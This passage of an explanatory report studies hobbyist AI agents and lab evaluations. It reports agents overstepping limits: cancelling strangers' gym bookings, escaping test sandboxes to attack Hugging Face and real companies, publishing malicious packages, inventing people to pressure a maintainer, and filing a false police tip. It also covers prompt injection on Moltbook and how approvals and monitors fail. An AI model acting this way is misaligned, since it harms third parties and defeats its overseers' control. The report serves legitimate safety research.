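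Oliver Smith, a researcher at Aikido, offers two possible explanations. Safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones. A model that would refuse an order to remove a stranger from a waiting list may still do it in small steps after a polite question. Alternatively, models may lose track of the ethical context over a long series of repeated actions and tool calls.

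If indirect wording causes the failures, short conversations should go wrong about as often as long ones, whereas if length is the cause, failures should be concentrated towards the end of conversations. Five of Aikido's nine runs got past the booking limit after a single message from the user, which seems to fit indirect wording better, although one message can set off a long string of tool calls. The two cancellation cases are too few to support either explanation.

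Rathbun is a less clear example. When a maintainer closed its proposal, the agent escalated, whereas most contributors would have revised the code or left. But if its character file did prime it for drama, the agent was following its instructions fairly closely, and the case is better evidence of what owners write in these files than of how models respond to setbacks.

Better models might avoid this mistake. The model recognized that it shouldn't have tested on a real reservation, but only after the cancellation, and extended thinking might help it recognize this beforehand. But greater capability could also make the problem worse. In its system card for Opus 4.6, quoted by The Hacker News, Anthropic reported "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" as one of the areas where misaligned behavior had increased compared with an older model, though not by enough to affect its decision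 to release the model.

### Finding a way and taking it

Much of the disagreement about capability comes from treating two probabilities as one. For an agent to do this kind of harm, it has to find a harmful route to its goal, and then it has to use it. If it finds one with probability f, and uses a route it has found with probability u, the chance of harm in a given task is

h = f × u

A more skilled model finds such routes more often (raising f), and a model with better judgement uses them less often (lowering u). Suppose an older model finds a route like the one in the gym's API in 10% of tasks and uses it half the time, while a newer one finds it in 80% of tasks and uses it a tenth of the time. The newer model is a fifth as likely to use a route it finds, but it does harm in 8% of tasks, compared with 5% for the older one. Its developers could be right that it behaves much better while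 its critics are right that more strangers are losing their places.

For any particular obstacle, the harm can't keep rising indefinitely. Once a model finds the flaw in the gym's server nearly every time, f can hardly rise, and any further gain in judgement reduces the harm. By then, however, the model may be finding flaws in systems that its predecessors could not get into, such as a bank's, where one lapse does more harm than the loss of a place in a class.

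Published results mostly report how often an agent acted beyond its instructions. Aikido counted the runs in which the model cancelled somebody's booking, but it would be more informative to know how often the model discovered that it could cancel one and didn't. Two cancellations in ten runs would be far more worrying from a model that noticed the missing check only twice and exploited it both times than from one that noticed it in every run and held back in eight.

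A better experiment would therefore record both steps for several generations of models, with about 75 runs of each. It would include a plain request to book a class, a hint like the ones in Aikido's prompts, and an explicit order to cancel someone's place, with extended thinking on and off. In some runs, the server could also return a notice that members may cancel only their own reservations, without enforcing it. If an agent stops when it sees the notice, it probably hadn't recognized the rule before. Cancelling the booking after reading the notice would be a more serious problem, and if stronger models did this more often, that would be good evidence for the view that the gym case is a warning.

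Booking companies could supply figures from ordinary use, which laboratories cannot. Once a company adds the missing check for who owns a reservation, its server will refuse every attempt to cancel someone else's, and it can log each refusal along with the total number of cancellations. Where agents identify themselves, the company could track the rate of their refused attempts from month to month as owners move to newer models, without relying on anyone to notice an attempt or post a screenshot of it.

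## Whether owners can supervise and stop their agents

Many remedies for hobbyist agents assume that the owner reads carefully and can stop the agent when it goes wrong. For example, requiring the owner to approve every deletion protects an inbox only if the owner reads the requests. Nobody has published figures on how often OpenClaw owners read requests carefully or stop their agents. The closest figures are Anthropic's for Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users for approval by default before it ran a command.

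### Approving without reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they can be selective about less routine decisions.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by planting a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic screening, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that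 auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly may also be overrepresented among those later requests. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a mock environment on someone else's code. Anthropic also had a product to promote. People guarding their own files would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to be reliable.

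Many users also reduce the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening.

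That is plausible, but people mostly interrupted to steer the work. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger, so the rise is weak evidence that experienced users would catch a harmful action.

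### How far this applies to hobbyists

Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can test and compare results before releasing them. An owner can't test an agent's email to a landlord this way.

Claude Code at first asked its users before each action, and they loosened the rules over time. A standard OpenClaw installation runs commands without asking, so its owner starts with roughly the permissions an experienced Claude Code user ends up granting, but without the practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The approval data come from sessions with a person at the keyboard, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A hobbyist agent that works overnight may have nobody watching it for eight hours.

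The exact percentages therefore don't carry over, but people probably still tend to stop reading a long series of mostly harmless requests. Hobbyists might notice a badly worded email more readily than a dangerous command.

Some hobbyists want to approve their agents' actions. Human oversight made up 10% of the security advice that Akhond and colleagues collected, and one user reported asking the agent to get confirmation before making any changes. An instruction like that is only text in the agent's context, so the agent can lose it, as Yue's agent did in the inbox case.

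### Spending while the owner sleeps

No one has counted how many hobbyists run agents overnight, but being able to do so is a large part of the appeal. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on waking up to find that an agent had done eight hours of work. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of a consulting firm, thought it reasonable to have an agent scan LinkedIn messages overnight but was not sure he would let it answer customers.

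A Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' sample woke up to find that an agent had been stuck in a retry loop and had used about 2 million tokens in 6 hours.

An agent can use even more tokens when nothing has gone wrong. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" is a scheduled check for pending tasks. Notebookcheck describes a user whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens of context to Claude Opus for each check, at $0.75 per check. About 25 checks in one night used 3 million tokens, 50% more than the retry loop, and cost $18.75. At the same price per token, the retry loop would have cost about $12.50.

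These small sums add up. The idle checks alone would cost about $250 a week, and Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports spending over $400 on Claude in a week.

Configuration mistakes can make agents spend much faster. Mojabi (2026), in *How a Silent Cron Loop Burned Through My Entire AI Token Budget*, describes scheduled jobs that were supposed to run in separate sessions. An outdated setting sent several of them into the main chat, which used up the whole budget in 20 minutes. Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* traces a runaway at 3 a.m. partly to a rule that made the agent check its status after every response, creating a feedback loop. The owner removed the rule and specified exactly what the heartbeat should return. Both are tooling faults, and a framework could detect such loops automatically.

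### Hard caps

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer opts out. A warning email is not enough, because it may arrive at midnight and the spending can continue until morning. Willison expects that most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, and would let those that don't want their applications to fail over a budget tick a box to remove the cap.

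Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* counts five new spending controls from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google between 18 June and 26 August 2026. Owners still have to find the right setting. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that a spending alert at OpenAI does not stop requests, and customers have to turn on a separate hard limit.

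An agent can spend somewhat more than even a hard limit allows. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) set a ceiling of one cent in two tests, but spending reached an estimated 48 and 40 cents because the system stopped the agent only after it had crossed the ceiling. An overshoot of 47 cents hardly matters on a $50 budget, but the total overshoot grows if many agents are working at once. A stricter system would set aside the maximum cost of each call before making it.

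The simplest spending cap for a hobbyist is prepaid credit with no bank card attached. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends this because the service stops when the balance reaches zero. The cap protects against large bills but very little else, since an agent can delete an inbox or cancel a stranger's gym booking for a few cents.

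### Why a stop message can fail

Owners who run an agent from their phone will naturally try to stop it by sending a message, but the message may have to go through the same channel as the agent's tasks. If the agent is in the middle of a turn, the framework may hold the message in a queue until the turn ends, by which time the agent may have finished deleting emails. If the framework adds the message to the context sooner, the model still can't respond until its next call, and a script already deleting a thousand emails will keep running in the meantime. Even then, the model receives the order as text alongside the original task, and will probably follow it but isn't guaranteed to. The public accounts of Yue's case don't establish which of these problems kept her agent going.

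A stop mechanism outside the model works regardless of what the model outputs. The gateway, for instance, can recognise a fixed command and end the run without passing it to the model. The owner can also shut down the process or the machine. Cancelling the agent's access at the email provider helps even if part of the job is running on another computer. Owners need to set up such a mechanism in advance, because someone who can reach the machine only by messaging the agent has no independent way to stop it.

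Budgets have the same weakness if the agent has to check them itself. A reader commenting on Jolaosho's *How I added hard spending limits to AI agents* (2026) pointed out that an agent has to choose to use a budget-checking tool and then obey a refusal. An agent that ignores its budget could also skip the check.

Claude Code's auto mode stops the model after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, and asks the user what to do, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

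How much damage a runaway agent does depends on how fast it acts and how long it continues:

damage = rate of harmful actions × (time to notice + time to stop)

A better stop button lets owners stop an agent faster, but it doesn't help them notice a problem. It would have helped Yue, who was watching and had to run to her computer, but would have done almost nothing for the owner who slept through the retry loop. Overnight, owners need protections that work automatically, such as a spending cap or a rule that pauses the agent after 20 deletions.

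### Owners without technical skills

In early 2026, an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned people who couldn't understand how to run a command line that "this is far too dangerous a project for you to use safely", according to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*.

The warning was reasonable, but being able to use the command line is a poor test of who can use an agent safely. *Who is OpenClaw for?* notes that people can install OpenClaw by pasting a single line, and a guided set-up then gets it running. But running an agent properly takes some experience of managing servers, and many people who can follow the installation steps don't understand the security implications of the access they are granting. Yue's case shows that technical knowledge doesn't guarantee safe use either.

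Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for people without a technical background. It explains seven risks and gives a defence for each. It also includes a skill that applies some of the settings automatically. They have not yet studied whether people adopt the advice or whether it works.

Owners need to take some of the steps only once, such as giving the agent a user account without administrator rights and paying for model use in advance. They are also supposed to check that each high-risk action matches what they intended, which requires continuing attention. In Anthropic's test, 86% of professional testers failed to make a similar check. The one-off steps are therefore more promising, especially if the software takes them by default.

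### Automatic checks and declining attention

Better interfaces could make approvals more useful. Akhond and colleagues describe an OpenClaw repair that made pending actions easier to see before the owner approved them. The much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people might pay more attention to a few important questions than to hundreds of small ones. But they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

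Automatic checks could spare owners most of the work of supervising their agents. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work, but the difference is consistent with the experiment on testers.

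Auto mode's final check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. The check also treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction, which would have been useful in the gym case.

However, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenClaw owners may not have this check.

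Others argue that owners pay less attention as agents become more reliable, which Rehberger calls the normalization of deviance. Goldman reports that Yue's agent had worked in a test inbox for weeks before she gave it access to her real one. Automatic checks may also give owners fewer chances to notice problems. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

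But owners who pay less attention to a more reliable agent can lose only a small part of its benefit. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions in every 1,000 and its owner catches 17% of them, so 8.3 get through. If a better agent proposes only one and the owner now catches 5%, 0.95 get through. Owners who catch only 17% would let through about a fifth more if they stopped reading. Someone who normally catches 90% would let through ten times as many.

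The greater danger is still that owners will trust a reliable agent with more, such as a bank account.

### Testing supervision over time

An experiment with hobbyists lasting at least six months could show which effect is stronger. Researchers would recruit OpenClaw owners, including some who had never used a command line, and divide them into three groups. One group would have to approve every action, another only irreversible actions, and the third would rely mainly on automatic checks. With the owners' consent, the researchers would occasionally replace an approval request with one for a dangerous action that could not run.

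The researchers would also vary how often the agents made visible mistakes. If owners of the more reliable agents missed dangerous requests more often, even when they saw only two or three requests a week, better interfaces would not be enough. If those owners still caught the dangerous requests, the main problem would be the number of requests. The team should also record which accounts people connected each month, because growing access could add more risk than a fall in mistakes removes.

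Unannounced drills could test whether owners can stop their agents. An agent would start an obviously wrong but reversible job, such as moving emails into the wrong folder. Researchers would measure how long the owner took to notice and how many emails the agent moved after the owner told it to stop. Half the drills would take place at night.

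## Agents that interact with other agents

An owner who closely supervises an agent may still have no control over the other agents whose messages it reads. When Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in the last week of January 2026, many people asked whether contact between agents is dangerous in itself. Humans were responsible for much of what alarmed observers there, so experiments in which researchers knew who was running each agent provide better evidence.

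### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, and under the rules people may only read. To sign up an agent, its owner gave it a skill from the site and confirmed ownership with a post on X. Under the skill's instructions, the agent was to wait at least four hours between visits. The skill also listed possible topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. OpenClaw's heartbeat started each visit, and the agent could then post, reply or do nothing.

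More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Accounts debated whether they were conscious, founded a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a secret language.

At first, the site did not check who was writing. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent, and the database leak exposed every key. Wiz's Gal Nagli explains in Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. According to Business Today (2026), a person pretending to be a bot wrote the post that impressed Karpathy, which called for private spaces away from human observers.

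In February Moltbook added a test meant to keep people out. An account had to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle in scrambled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. But a person can write a script that sends the puzzle to a model and then posts whatever the person likes, so passing the test shows at most that the poster had access to a model. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the security firm 10a Labs, notes that people can also solve the puzzle by hand. The study found two spam campaigns in the site's first weeks, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

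*On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls even the bots' own posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the agents and write their prompts. *Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a post has real causes and effects. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. Ash, an agent in the study, wrote on Moltbook about wiping its own email set-up. Ash's owner had prompted the post by asking it to write about the previous day, but the wipe had really happened. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft.

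### Telling people and agents apart

Li tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that runs on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals irregular. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

A perfectly regular account scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify.

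This method probably mistakes many unattended agents for steered ones. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can post irregularly because its owner's laptop shut down, it ran out of tokens or somebody mentioned it. It can also visit without posting. If an agent visits exactly every four hours and posts with probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. Interruptions have a bigger effect. Moltbook shut down after the leak, for 44 hours by Li's account. Nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 give a CoV of 1.5, so if the calculation includes the shutdown, an agent that otherwise posts exactly every four hours can be mistaken for one steered by a human.

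Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also writes that the timer-driven agents resumed before people re-engaged, which contradicts this result. Every owner had to renew the agent's key by hand, so the order of return may mostly reflect which owners were paying attention.

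Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 51%). Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that they depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human" also fell almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism, even though Moltbook's own skill encouraged it. Fading novelty could explain much of these declines.

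The evidence of bot farming is much stronger. A script almost certainly ran the four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li analysed, nearly all of them on 5 February. When these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

Other studies do not establish whether agents or people wrote the posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that some of the content may come from people imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether accounts were non-human, including one that posted 6,384 times in 15 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) treats about 185,000 active accounts as AI and finds that activity and popularity follow much the same patterns as in human communities, which one would also expect if people were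 running many of the accounts.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 of their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and varied the personality file, the model or the operating rules. An agent given a personality file with instructions to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while an agent on the same model with an explainer's personality averaged 261. When only the model changed, averages ranged from 92 to 216 words.

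The researchers chose extreme personalities and ran only one agent of each kind, so their results don't establish that personality files generally matter more than models. They do show that an agent can post with nobody present and still be playing a character its owner wrote, which is a kind of steering that no analysis of timing can detect.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Each agent had its own email account, access to the chat service Discord and no restrictions on its tools. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents did better than expected. The study was meant to show what can happen, and the paper gives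 no failure rates.

Many of the failures came from obeying the wrong person. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole message. A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash by copying the owner's display name. Ash noticed in the original channel, where it could compare account numbers, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor and deleted its own memory files. But agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages or follow commands hidden in an image.

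Nine of the study's sixteen cases needed only one agent, and the other seven give mixed evidence about how agents interact. In one, researchers told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, only 3% of what a single hobbyist agent stuck in a retry loop used in one night. Flux also mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and publicly posted its source code to compare, but it sorted out the confusion in about six minutes.

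Agents could also help each other. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked around differences between their machines. Doug later warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira's replies became more cautious.

Even when told to act autonomously, the agents mostly asked their owners for instructions. Faulty scheduling in that version of OpenClaw may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no change after an update.

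### Three ways contact could add risk

The evidence is uneven, both between the proposed mechanisms and within each one.

| Mechanism | Observed in ordinary use | Shown in tests | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions spread between agents | Hostile instructions on a site that agents read | An agent shares rules that an attacker can edit | An outbreak that keeps itself going |
| Agents on one model make the same error | No clear case | Two agents rely on the same faulty check | Large numbers failing together |
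| Nobody can tell who is responsible | An agent attacks a stranger, and its owner stays unknown for days | An agent spreads a false accusation for an impostor | Harm that passes through a chain of agents |

### Instructions that spread

*When Agents Talk* examined 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first seventeen days. A language model classed 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in a "manipulative" category that may be too broad, according to the paper. The more reliable figure is the 3,378 posts (1.48%) classed as malicious, which a security expert also reviewed. They included attempts to get agents to reveal credentials, run commands or install untrusted skills. An agent that read 100 posts at random would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

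The study emphasises that this danger exists whether people or agents wrote the posts. But if people wrote them, this is ordinary prompt injection that reaches an unusually large number of agents. The figures measure exposure, not how many agents followed the injected instructions.

Contact between agents adds a new risk only if an agent passes on the instructions it receives. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a holiday on which agents should try to shut each other down. Ash then sent Flux a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. It also sent the link, unprompted, to another agent, Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis obeyed the constitution, so the test shows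 that Ash passed the instructions on but not that a second agent followed them. When another researcher asked an agent to broadcast a disguised command to others, the agent decoded the message and refused.

Whether an attack can keep spreading depends on how many agents read each copy (n), the share of readers that obey (p) and the share of those that pass it on (s):

R = n × p × s

The attack grows if R, the average number of new copies each copy of the message produces, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. If 0.2% of the agents that read the message obey it, and each of those reposts it once, every copy needs more than 500 readers for the attack to grow. A small group chat has too few readers for that, but a popular post on a large forum might have enough. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents adapted little to each other and that no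 account gained lasting influence. This suggests that ideas don't spread easily between them, though an attack has to work on each agent only once.

### Errors in common

A second agent is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two agents misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss an attack is

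p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that one agent misses it. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second agent stops slightly less than half of what the first lets through.

A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the same Discord account that the email said was compromised. If the account had really been stolen, they would have trusted the thief. The two agents then congratulated each other on catching the trick.

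Doug and Mira ran on the same model, but they also had the same owner and the same way of checking identity, so the model may not have caused the problem. When a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Agents on the same model can evidently behave differently, but two anecdotes are too few to show how often they do.

### Tracing an agent's actions

Ash's email reset shows that many parties could share the blame for one agent's action. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete a message containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email set-up with the researcher's approval, but the message stayed on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the fault lies with the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access limits, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands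 or the company that trained the model.

In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a man was planning violence, gave an invented name for him, and asked Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts within minutes. The researchers knew who had given the order, but anyone outside the experiment would have seen only an accusation from an agent's email address.

In ordinary use, finding the person behind an agent can be hard, as the Rathbun case showed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that Moltbook's weak checks and leaked tokens made identities ambiguous. A record of which account posted something therefore doesn't prove who was behind it. Better identification would help, and the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for agent identity in February 2026. But identifying an agent's owner wouldn't settle who should pay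 if the owner had followed the instructions and a stranger had tricked the agent.

Longer chains, in which one agent's output leads a second agent to harm someone through a third, would be harder to trace. The evidence for such chains is still mostly theoretical.

### A forum with known agents

Researchers could settle much of this with a private copy of Moltbook and several hundred agents whose owners, models and settings they know. They would post a harmless instruction, such as adding an unusual word to the next message, and count how many agents obeyed it and passed it on. Some forums would contain agents running a single model, and others a mixture of models. As a control, the same agents would read the same instruction on an ordinary web page. If they obeyed equally often, contact between agents would mainly increase the number of agents an instruction reaches. If they obeyed more often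 when the instruction came from another agent, the contact itself would be a weakness.

Researchers could use the same forums to test whether agents tend to make the same mistakes, by comparing how often pairs of agents miss the same attack with the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. They could also test Li's timing method by prompting some agents by hand, leaving others alone, and checking whether the method distinguishes the two groups.

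The team would test attribution by staging small incidents and giving outside investigators only the records a victim could normally obtain. It would measure how often the investigators named the right person, how long they took, and how much worse they did with each extra agent in the chain.

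## Whether the same failures appear in companies and laboratories

AI companies and government testing institutes have security staff, write much of their own agent software and work with the newest models. If a failure that hobbyists report also happens there, immature hobbyist software can't be its whole cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all disclosed that agents under test had acted against real systems outside the test. Most of these agents had been told to break into something, unlike a hobbyist's agent asked to book a gym class, so comparing the two requires some care.

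### The summer's incidents

In early July, OpenAI was running very hard hacking exercises, mainly with a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customers.

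Most of the agents involved were stuck. The set of 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the piece of data they needed but wrongly expected the grading software to require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this could not improve their score.

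Anthropic then searched its own records. It reports that it found four incidents in seven test runs, including one its first search had missed, and nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. In each incident, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data in what the instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet.

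In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The last case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

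Irregular, the contractor named in Anthropic's first report, made a similar mistake when testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfiguration left one of those tests open to the internet too.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

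| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two models is probably too large to be due to chance, but the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others. The 21% is therefore an uncertain estimate even for this one exercise.

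### What the tests asked for

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these cases. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, takes the cases more seriously. He points out that several developers have the same problem despite strong financial reasons to fix it, which suggests that it is hard to train away.

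UK AISI's runs give each of them some support. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without leaving the permitted area. An agent ordered to attack and given a seemingly impossible task is in a very different situation from one asked to tidy a calendar. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still targeted outsiders. It had not been told not to, because the institute had assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction.

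The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual framework and instructions. This is the best evidence for the young-software view in any of the laboratory cases, because the software and instructions around the model made so much difference. It is less reassuring for hobbyists, because OpenAI tested its own product's protections and OpenClaw supplies different ones.

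Anthropic made a similar check and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

### Answers that don't match actions

Anthropic at first largely accepted its models' own explanations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude had kept describing the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. In September the company withdrew that assessment. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, and the copies recognised that a system was real much more often than the agent had during its task. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way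 allows it to carry on, combined with recklessness.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the British case in more detail. They summarised the record of the run from just before the attack, as a framework does during a long task. They then added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it directly about its target.

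With 16 of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked in every trial. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

These trials come close to testing whether a framework could prevent what happened to Summer Yue's inbox. If her agent overstepped because compression had removed her restriction, a framework could solve the problem by putting it back. In the trials, the summary included the restriction, and the model mostly obeyed it but sometimes didn't. The same summary also described a half-finished attack, which made the trials a harsher test than managing an inbox, so the 12% violation rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would ignore an owner's rule about email.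 It does suggest that some violations would remain even if the framework restored the restriction.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). In many attacks, the model also did not mention possible harm in its written reasoning. Depending on the model, such mentions appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

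In Aikido's imitation of the gym's website, Opus 4.6 cancelled a stranger's reservation and then accurately explained why it shouldn't have. The British trials show the same mismatch between actions and stated judgment when the question is asked separately from the task. An owner who gets sensible answers about what an agent would never do therefore learns less than it seems about how the agent will act with access to a mailbox.

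### Overreach in ordinary work

The closest matches to hobbyist incidents come from tasks unrelated to hacking. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

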